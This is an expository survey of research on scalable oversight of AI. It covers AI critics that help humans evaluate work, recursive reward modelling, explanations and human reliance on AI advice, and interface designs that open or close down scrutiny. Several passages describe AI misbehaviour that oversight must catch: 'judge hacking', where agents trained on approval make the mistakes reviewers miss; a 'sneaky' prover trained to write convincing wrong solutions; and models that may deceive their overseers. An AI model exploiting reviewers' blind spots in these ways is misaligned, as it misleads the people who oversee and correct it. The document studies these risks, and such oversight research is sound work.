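*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compares recursive reward modelling with a two-step debate. In the debate, the writer does best when a person would accept no criticism of the report as valid, so the person only has to judge criticisms. In recursive reward modelling, the writer does best when a person helped by an assistant finds no flaws in the report, so the person has to judge both the assistant's criticisms and the report itself.

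### Three results that could count as success

A developer who gave people these assistants might hope for any of the following:

- People rate the reports more highly.
- People's ratings are closer to those a careful expert would give.
- People can say which parts of the help their ratings rest on, and could overrule them.

These results can occur separately. Suppose an expert would give the pipe report 3 out of 7 because its main cost estimate misquotes a source. A person working alone misses this and gives it 5. If *A*₁ writes clear summaries but also misses the misquotation, the person may find the report easier to follow and raise the rating to 6, which is further from the expert's.

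If *A*₁ reports the misquotation, the person may lower the rating to 3, like the expert. The person might have checked the source or just copied *A*₁'s verdict, but only someone who checked the source could have overruled *A*₁ if it had been wrong. This distinction applies the standard of reasonable acceptance or rejection to *A*₁'s help as well as to the report.

An experimenter can test for this by making some of the assistant's checks wrong. If people's ratings follow the wrong checks as often as the right ones, the assistant is in effect doing the rating. Their ratings may still match an expert's as long as the assistant is reliable.

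Because assistants can also leave something out, Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose a list of things to evaluate and another criticise the list for omissions.

### How errors build up

Suppose each of three levels passes on a sound judgement 95% of the time, and failures at different levels are independent. The chance that all three levels hold is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

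If each level is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten levels of a ten-level chain will be right about 60% of the time. For all three levels of a three-level chain to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 98.3% of the time.

Errors also build up within a level. If a rating depends on 20 source checks, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. Some mistakes will be too small to affect the rating, so this calculation overstates how often errors change it.

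If people caught and corrected half the errors at each of the three levels, the chance that all three are correct would rise from 86% to 93%. Leike and colleagues suggested training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them.

As with juries, cross-checking works less well when assistants make the same mistakes. Suppose two assistants each miss a share *ε* of the bad citations, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The chance that both miss a bad citation is:

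*ε*² + *ρε*(1 − *ε*)

If two assistants each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.7, both miss 7.3%, so the second assistant adds little. Leike and colleagues allowed all the agents to share parameters or even be copies of one model, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

If all three levels failed on the same cases, all three would be right 95% of the time, rather than the 86% expected if they failed independently. But no level would catch another's mistake, and their agreement would give the person no extra reason for confidence.

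### Early experiments with assisted judges

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument in pieces, a method called factored evaluation. The arguments supported claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. People did the work without any machine learning, as Owain Evans noted when introducing the results on the forum LessWrong.

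When people judged the main claim without supporting steps, they told true claims from false ones no better than chance. They did better when the argument included one or two levels of supporting claims, because they could spot implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. Ought called its analysis exploratory and acknowledged limitations in its methods. A person who sees only one step also cannot notice evidence that the whole argument omits.

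In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested AI assistance on a harder task. People read summaries of particular aspects of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed as many faults in the summaries as they could. Some of them also saw eight criticisms from an AI model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

People listed about 50% more faults with help. But they might have been accepting invalid criticisms, so Saunders and colleagues also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. The writer then judged the criticisms that other people made:

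| Misleading summaries | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of valid criticisms barely changed, but people made more criticisms overall. The figures imply that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, people missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

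The average rating of AI-written summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when people had help. A developer who wanted higher ratings would consider this a failure. The hidden flaws suggest that people with help were better judges, although they don't show that 4.9 was closer to the right rating. Seeing eight criticisms might lead someone to mark down even a good summary.

Saunders and colleagues also found that their models seemed able to recognise some flawed answers but not to explain what was wrong with them. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. An assistant that reports no flaw may therefore still have information that would have changed the person's rating.

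### Critics that find bugs and invent them

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used human ratings to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that criticises code. Most of its training examples contained subtle bugs that contractors had added on purpose. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

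CriticGPT found many more of the added bugs than contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred AI criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. Longer criticisms contained more real bugs and more false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training.

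Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors without help. They often deleted some of its comments, so they were at least able to overrule it. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, people edited only 15.3% of the AI criticisms they used.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the person said the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a criticism, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

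The comparison suggests that the critic pointed out problems people had missed, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the answers. The 24% refers only to answers where the critic had reported a problem, and those were probably worse than average. Some reviewers may also have lowered their ratings because the criticism was persuasive.

McAleese and colleagues assumed that finding more bugs would lead to better training. The ideal test would have been to train one system on ratings from people with a critic and another on ratings from people without one, then compare the code the two systems wrote, but this was too expensive. They said the assumption might not hold, because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and training can exploit any consistent bias.

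### Does a third level help?

Critics can also critique other critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether each further level makes judging easier. At the first level, a person saw two answers to a multiple-choice question, wrote a critique and chose an answer. At the second level, a person also saw two first-level critiques. At the third, a person saw two second-level critiques as well.

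When people did all the work, accuracy on school mathematics questions rose from 66.3% for people answering alone to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8% over three levels of critique. Much of this gain came from the extra effort. A majority vote among people answering separately, with about the same total effort as the third level, was right 85.9% of the time, so the critiques added almost 8 percentage points beyond that.

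Wen, Lou and colleagues then used AI models, Qwen2.5 7B and the larger Qwen2.5 72B, to write the answers and critiques for harder questions. The 32 human participants were less accurate than the models when they answered alone. Their accuracy at each level was:

| Questions and model | Alone | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
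| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People did much better when they saw the AI answers. They were also more accurate than the AI outputs from the level below in 10 of 12 comparisons, so they were usually doing more than copying. But in three of the four rows, the third level was less accurate than the second. If each test had 64 questions, as in the experiments without AI, these drops amount to one to three questions. The results therefore give little evidence about whether a third level helps.

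Wen, Lou and colleagues also left out some of the most difficult cases by removing questions that a model always answered correctly or always wrongly. If a model gets a question wrong every time, its critiques are likely to contain the same mistake, and the person may have nothing correct to choose from.

In a separate test without people, two smaller AI models acted as critics. When shown two wrong answers, one model reached the correct answer 13.6% of the time and the other 1.1%. The second model was correct 55.5% of the time when shown one right and one wrong answer. Later levels were no better at recovering from two wrong inputs. These models are old and small, but the result illustrates how an error can pass upwards when both inputs share it.

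None of these experiments tested recursive reward modelling in full. A full test would require training an assistant on human ratings, using its help to train a more capable agent, using that agent's help to train another, and checking the final agent's work against known answers. No such test with human judges seems to have appeared. McAleese and colleagues described their critic as only the first step, and did not know whether further steps would work.

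### When every part is right but the whole is wrong

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) considered one of the hardest jobs developers might give such a system. AI agents would do the research needed to decide whether a more capable successor is safe, and people would review it. Assuming that the agents are not trying to sabotage the research, they explained, by argument rather than experiment, why reviewers might still approve a badly mistaken conclusion.

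Some of the work in a safety assessment lacks clear criteria, and people judge it badly. For example, a reviewer might have to decide how much to infer about the successor from an experiment on a deliberately flawed model. Recursive reward modelling can divide the assessment into smaller questions, but experts will still disagree on some of them. Bowkis and colleagues thought the division would be useful if each question was easier to judge than the whole. It is not yet known whether this is the case for this kind of research.

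Judge hacking is a risk here too, because agents trained on reviewers' approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI agents may also make mistakes no human researcher would make, and may produce more research than people have time to review carefully.

People can combine sound studies badly. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 10 million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, and every study would miss the danger if it were wrong. Then the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%.

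An assistant could check each study, and a person could correctly approve all ten, without either noticing the shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues argued that existing oversight methods, including recursive reward modelling and debate, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain findings that are related in this way. Being able to overrule one assistant would not help the person much, because none of the checks is wrong.

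They suggested testing new methods on research that is already complete, so that experimenters know the results, but too recent to be in a model's training data. One group could also use AI agents to hide errors in a collection of papers while another group, with AI assistance, tried to find them.

### A judge who sees only the outcome

In recursive reward modelling, a person may rate a report without knowing how the agent produced it. Leike and colleagues let users rate the agent's reasoning too, but did not require it. They warned that rating the reasoning might be difficult if people could not interpret the model.

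A good reason to leave it optional is that Leike and colleagues wanted agents to find solutions people would not have thought of. Their example was a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A judge who insisted on familiar reasoning might have penalised the move.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, pointed out that the basic method did not include feedback on reasoning, and analysed a version that adds oversight of the models themselves. A person with an AI assistant would look for signs of deception or other dangerous behaviour, possibly using tools that reveal some of what happens inside a model, and training would make such behaviour less likely. Hubinger was unsure whether this oversight would work, because a model trained by reward modelling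 might be more prone to deceive, or might be better at helping to detect deception.

Without such oversight, two agents that produce the same report receive the same rating, even if one carefully compared the costs of replacing the pipes and the other learned which kinds of figures *A*₁ never questions. The rating would encourage both ways of working, though the agents' next reports could differ greatly in quality.

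A person can still have good reason to accept the pipe report if it contains the evidence needed to check its conclusion. They can open the sources and question the calculations, however the agent arrived at them. These checks give more reason to accept this report than to trust the agent's next one unread.

Rating outcomes also helps little when they arrive too late, as they would for a twenty-year plan. Leike and colleagues suggested splitting an agent into one part that writes a plan people can read and another that carries it out. The user, as judge, could then review the plan and question or approve it before any harm occurred. However, a readable plan may not reveal why the agent chose it.

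## When does an explanation help people reject a wrong answer?

An explanation protocol has no opponent to point out a wrong answer. A persuasive explanation does little harm if the answer is right, but a good explanation of a wrong answer would have to help people reject the claim it was written to support.

### Plausible, faithful and checkable

An explanation is plausible if it sounds convincing, faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its answer, and checkable if a person can use it to find out whether the answer is right. Suppose an AI system says that 8,633 is not a prime number, and that it got this answer from a list in its training data. Each of these explanations has only one of the three properties:

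| Explanation | Plausible? | Faithful? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I tried every possible divisor and one of them worked." | Yes | No | No |
| A printout of the internal calculations that produced the answer | No | Yes | No |
| "89, 97", which the system worked out afterwards | No | No | Yes |

The two numbers alone may puzzle a reader at first, but multiplying them gives 8,633, which shows that it is not prime. To check the claim about divisors, the reader would have to repeat the search. If the system wrongly said that the prime number 8,641 was not prime, it could make the same claim about divisors, but it could not produce two smaller numbers that multiply to 8,641.

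A person can check an answer without knowing how the system reached it, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calls "verifiability without transparency". Faithful explanations are more useful for finding faults in a system or predicting how it will behave on other questions.

### Two rates for appropriate reliance

People rely on advice appropriately when they follow it if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure such reliance, describes an approach based on two rates. In this approach, people answer a question alone, see the AI system's advice and then answer again.

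- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which people switched to the right answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the advice was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which people kept the right answer, out of those where they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

Suppose an experimenter records 100 such cases with explanations and 100 without:

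| First answer and advice | Cases | Right in the end, no explanation | Right in the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, advice right | 60 | 45 | 54 |
| Person right, advice wrong | 40 | 12 | 6 |

Explanations raise relative AI reliance, the rate at which people accept right advice, from 45/60 (75%) to 54/60 (90%). But they halve relative self-reliance, the rate at which people reject wrong advice, from 12/40 (30%) to 6/40 (15%). The number of right answers still rises from 57 to 60, because the advice is right in 60 of the 100 cases. If it had been right in only 40, the number of right answers would have fallen from 48 to 45 at the same rates. An explanation that only makes people more likely to follow advice can therefore look helpful when the advice is usually right.

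Real explanations can have this effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features of the case, and to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging a person's reliance on an AI system by whether each final answer was right. If the system is right 99.999% of the time and the person 60% of the time, the person should follow the system, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. The paper proposes calling reliance appropriate when people follow whichever of the two is more likely to be right. This standard is fairer to the person, but a developer still needs to know how often people catch wrong answers, particularly if the system is learning from their verdicts.

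Many experiments show people the advice before they answer, so there is no first answer to compare with the final one. These experiments report how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

### Early experiments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies that had found benefits from explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than people using it, so people could have improved just by agreeing with it more often. They chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate: deciding whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition.

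On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights of the words behind the answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any task. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, they made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

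For book reviews, by contrast, when the system was wrong, people did about 5% better with explanations than with its confidence alone. Most people could recognise these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggested that seeing such obvious errors may have taught them to rely on the system less.

One possible reason for results like these is that people don't think critically about the explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make them do so. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system, which identified that ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and gave reasons. Some people saw its advice immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. When the system had picked the wrong ingredient, the results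 were:

| Condition | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Designs meant to make people think | 27% | 48% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the designs meant to make people think reduced the harm, but people still did much better with no AI. Across all questions, people were no more accurate with these designs than when they saw the advice immediately. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so the experiment does not show whether answering before seeing the advice works better than having to wait for it.

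Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were true. Some participants saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time and judged about 78% of the claims correctly. Others saw the ten Wikipedia passages on which ChatGPT had based its explanation.

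Overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim. The difference appeared when Si and colleagues separated the claims that ChatGPT got right from those it got wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
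| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Wrong explanations left people less accurate than no help did. Adding the passages to the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on claims where the explanation was wrong. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones did not usually make them suspicious. When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. They would lose that clue if a model wrote more consistent explanations.

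### Does the explanation have to make the answer checkable?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They reviewed 29 published results to see whether a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five cases, and the combination did better in all five. It also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three people had done just as well without the explanation.

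Their clearest example is a maze. An AI system says there is a way through and draws the route. Following a route is much quicker than finding one, and the person will notice if it crosses a wall. But a bad route does not prove the maze has no way through. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one exit is not much help either, because the person also needs the routes to the other two.

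Many explanations in the reviewed studies showed which details had influenced the system. A system that wrongly calls a film review positive can highlight genuine praise, even though the review ends by condemning the film. Other questions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, have no answer that anyone can check at the time.

The thesis is persuasive, but the survey is weaker evidence for it than one might think from the numbers. The studies' results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. The categories are also hard to apply. For example, Fok and Weld classified Bansal and colleagues' written explanations of LSAT answers as not allowing verification, although a reader can compare such an explanation with the question. A better test would be to predict where explanations will help before running the experiment.

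### Experiments with newer language models

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, returned to LSAT questions with explanations from ChatGPT-5. Each of 80 people answered ten questions, and the AI system's advice was right on six. The researchers counted a recovery when a person rejected wrong advice and chose the right answer:

| What people saw | Agreed with right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
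|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped readers whether the advice was right or wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's thesis, because an LSAT question contains the information needed to answer it and readers can compare each step of the explanation with the text. But this doesn't explain why the experts' explanations, which came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, helped less. They were at most two sentences long, so they may have given readers less to check.

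The evidence on wrong advice is limited because each condition had only 20 people, who each saw four questions with wrong advice. The comparison is between 38 recoveries out of 80 and 22 out of 80. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, which may be a copying error, so it is unclear whether the difference in recovery is statistically significant. Even with the best explanations, people failed to recover from more than half of the wrong advice.

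The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing part of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people had an accuracy of 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI system's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised only their confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. In another experiment, people who read explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from only 16.2% of wrong advice, the lowest rate of any condition, though the differences between conditions were not quite significant (*p* = 0.055). People have to see a visual pattern themselves to check a description of it, and that is most of the work of solving the puzzle.

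Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately chose problems that people could not easily check. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. There were 25 people in each condition:

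| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's reasoning before it answered | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and displays of the model's reasoning raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. But in their figures, the model's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. This improved accuracy but did not help people reject wrong answers. The differences for wrong answers are small, each condition had about 100 such judgements, and the researchers report no significance tests for them.

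A third experiment found a similar imbalance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points overall. But people successfully overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.515).

Links to sources may do more than explanations to help people reject wrong answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. This agrees with Jain and colleagues' finding that people trusted an assistant more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. But people have to use the sources, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research in which few people did.

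On this evidence, people who see an explanation from a recent language model will probably accept more right answers but may not reject more wrong ones. The largest improvement in rejecting wrong answers came on LSAT questions, where people had the material they needed to test the explanation. This supports a weaker version of Fok and Weld's thesis, in which being able to check an answer helps people reject it when it is wrong but does not ensure that they will.

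### Giving evidence for and against

A system can also present evidence for and against the possible answers without recommending one. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this approach, called evaluative AI, in 2023. Fok and Weld suggest that it may keep people from fixating on the system's preferred answer, because people have to weigh the options themselves.

Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. When ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, people's accuracy rose from 35% with that explanation to 56% with both arguments. When the explanation was right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. If these rates held, showing both arguments would produce more correct verdicts only when the model was right less than 60% of the time. Showing both could still be better for training, where accepting a false claim is particularly harmful.

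Some of the benefit came from the model's failure to follow instructions. In 26.9% of their accounts of how they decided, people said that both arguments had led to the same answer. A model that could argue equally well for either side would not help people in this way.

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, but only about seven fewer per 100 judgements than people who saw just the answer. Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from explaining two possible answers instead of one. When they showed both explanations only if the AI system's confidence was low, people agreed with the system less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

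These designs resemble a short debate, but one model usually writes both sides, with no incentive to find the strongest objection. The judge may see a weak argument against a false claim and conclude that no better one exists.

### Training answers to be easier to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that were easier to check. Each round of training had two stages:

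1. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, including convincing wrong solutions from earlier rounds.
2. A larger model, the prover, learned to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

People then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. When the researchers trained the prover only to get right answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People took longer to judge them and made more mistakes. After the two-role training, people judged the model's helpful solutions about as well as those it wrote before training, and the helpful solutions were correct much more often.

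The helpful prover was still less accurate than the one trained only to get right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model could avoid it by reasoning in whatever way works best and then writing a separate proof for people to check. The proof might not show how the model actually reasoned, but people could still use it to test the answer.

Helping people reject wrong solutions takes more than making right ones clearer. People became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on, although this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws. The training therefore also produced a model better at writing convincing wrong solutions. The training required known answers for the rewards, so developers could not apply it directly to questions that nobody can answer. It also failed when the verifier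 was extremely small or as large as the prover.

### Checking costs time, and people may not like it

In Si and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 1.0 minute on each claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with the Wikipedia passages. That speed might make explanations the better choice for sorting large numbers of unimportant claims, but not when accepting a convincing false claim would do serious harm.

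Designs that make people think may also lead them to reject more correct advice, as *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) points out. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people rated these designs as more complex. The designs also seemed to help people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't.

People can rate a worse design more highly. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted the system more, or were keener to use it again, tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. People rated one-sided arguments helpful most often, 83.0% of the time, even though another model had written them after seeing the answer. They rated the original model's own reasoning helpful only 56.5% of the time.

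When people rated that reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and were correct 66.7% of the time. Reasoning that seemed helpful may have made people less careful, or people who had already accepted an answer may have rated the reasoning more generously.

People are sometimes most accurate with the explanations they find most satisfying. On the LSAT questions, they gave ChatGPT-5's explanations the highest average ratings for clarity, understanding and trust, and were also most accurate with them. A developer who has only the ratings cannot tell whether they are misleading, but deliberately including some wrong answers would help.

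## How can one tell that a design closes down scrutiny?

A design closes down scrutiny when it removes or discourages the questions, evidence or options that would let a judge reject a claim. Such a design can produce the same verdicts as an open one, since people may accept an explanation either because it resolved their doubts or because they had no way to raise any. A developer therefore has to look at how the design works and then test it.

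### Opening up and closing down

The terms "opening up" and "closing down" come from research on how governments assess new technologies. In *Opening up or closing down*, the policy researcher Andy Stirling asked whether an assessment opens up or closes down wider discussion of what to do. He argued that this question matters as much for public participation as for expert analysis, and had been neglected in both.

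According to *Empowering Designs* (Stirling, Leach and colleagues, 2007), an assessment closes down when it recommends one course of action, or very few, and barely explores the assumptions behind the recommendation. It opens up when it shows which course looks best under which assumptions. For example, a report on pesticides closes down if it says only "approve pesticide A". It opens up if it says that A looks best if crop yield matters most, B looks best if harm to bees matters more, and farmers who can rotate their crops may need neither.

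Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, warned that public consultations that emphasise consensus or a settled verdict can close down discussion as much as a narrow risk assessment does. In 2001, for example, a citizens' jury in Andhra Pradesh, India, considered the state government's farming plan, which included genetically modified crops. The 19 jurors, most of them women from marginalised groups, heard 13 expert witnesses and rejected the plan. Stirling and colleagues, some of whom had been involved, thought the jury had opened up a closed debate. But they thought aiming for a single verdict had hidden disagreements, and that it would have been better to set out the different lines of argument.

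Judges in oversight protocols often face narrower questions than governments do. If a claim is either true or false, a judge does nothing wrong by settling on one answer. *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"* (2008) distinguishes appraisal, which is gathering knowledge to inform a choice, from commitment, which is making the choice. A judge can commit to one answer after an appraisal that gave the other answer a fair chance.

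### Where a protocol can close down scrutiny

Suppose an AI system tells a regulator that a new pesticide is safe, and a judge has to decide whether to accept this. The designer of the protocol makes at least six decisions that affect how easily the judge could reject the claim:

| Decision | A design that closes down scrutiny | A more open design |
|---|---|---|
| Who words the question | The manufacturer asks whether the pesticide is "no worse than existing products". | The judge can change the question or add others. |
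| What evidence the judge may see | The system chooses which trial results to quote. | The judge can open every trial report. |
| Who may ask, and who ends the exchange | The system gives a presentation and the judge votes. | The judge can ask questions and request another round. |
| Which verdicts are possible | "Safe" or "unsafe" | "Not shown" is also possible. |
| Whether the critic is independent | The critic is a copy of the system and earns a reward when the judge accepts the claim. | The critic comes from another developer and earns a reward for finding real faults. |
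| What the system earns rewards for | The judge's agreement | Claims that later checks confirm |

The wording of the question can settle the answer before anyone presents evidence. Stirling pointed out that regulators might ask what would be safest, what would be safe enough, or only whether a product is "not worse than current worst practice", and that the answers can differ radically. A judge could answer a pesticide manufacturer's question correctly and still approve a product that nobody needs.

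AI debaters might also influence how the question is worded. Real users often ask ambiguous questions, and Michael and colleagues suggested that debaters may need to ask users what they mean. They warned that debaters could exploit this by persuading a user to accept an interpretation that leads to an answer against the user's interests. This could happen even if the debate itself is entirely fair.

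The effect of limiting judges' evidence depends on the protocol. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges always relied on what others chose to quote, but in debates the opponent could quote a passage that a dishonest speaker had left out.

Judges themselves sometimes end an exchange too soon. In a third of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. The small penalty for each extra round may have encouraged this. Michael and colleagues suggested requiring a second round, requiring another round after any change of mind, or rewarding correct verdicts more generously.

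An interface can discourage a verdict without forbidding it. Suppose "accept" is a large button beside the system's explanation, while "not shown" is in a menu and requires a written justification. The explanation opens automatically, but reaching the trial reports takes four clicks. Judges are free to read the reports and withhold judgement, but few will do either. A reviewer can quickly spot this by counting the steps each option requires.

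A critic needs both an incentive to object and the ability to find errors. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the generator and critic had opposing rewards but were the same model, so the critic had an incentive to object but might have missed the same errors as the generator. A critic from another developer might notice different errors, but would be little help if it too were rewarded for the judge's agreement.

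### A system trained for endorsement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, deliberately rewarded agreement. They built a system that writes statements for groups of people who disagree about a political question, and trained it to make those statements as widely acceptable as possible. They called it the Habermas Machine, because Habermas's theory of communicative action had inspired it. In most of the experiments, groups of about five people went through these steps:

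1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to choose which drafts to show.
4. The group ranks the statements it sees, and each person privately criticises the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the group ranks those.
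6. Each person chooses between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

The Habermas Machine is a useful case because its makers measured what happened to dissent when a system aimed for approval. It is not a method for checking claims, since the questions usually have no correct answer and each person is the best authority on whether a statement reflects their own view.

Tessler and colleagues compared their system with human mediators, who were not professionals but participants with some training and the promise of a bonus for each statement the group preferred. People preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44% of the time. The system's statements were longer on average (126 words compared with 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers took length into account. This comparison did not include a round of criticism.

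Groups also became less divided. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase when people only read and rated each other's opinions, without a group statement. The effect may not be specific to AI, because positions converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won.

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the system had achieved this by ignoring minorities. They used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticism raised the minority's weight slightly above its proportional share.

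This is good evidence against the simplest worry, that the system would just flatter the majority. But the measure shows only where a statement falls between the two sides, and a well-placed statement could still leave out the minority's best reason. Outside raters found no clear difference between the system's statements and the human mediators' in how well they included the minority's view. As people changed their own positions, the majority grew in 29–32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20–26%.

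### What critics object to

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes several criticisms of the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never said discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of training data, voting rule and target each build in a view of what discussion is for, and, with Oleart, that such systems make political conflicts look like technical problems. *Computation and Deliberation*, in *Communications of the ACM*, adds that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic discussion.

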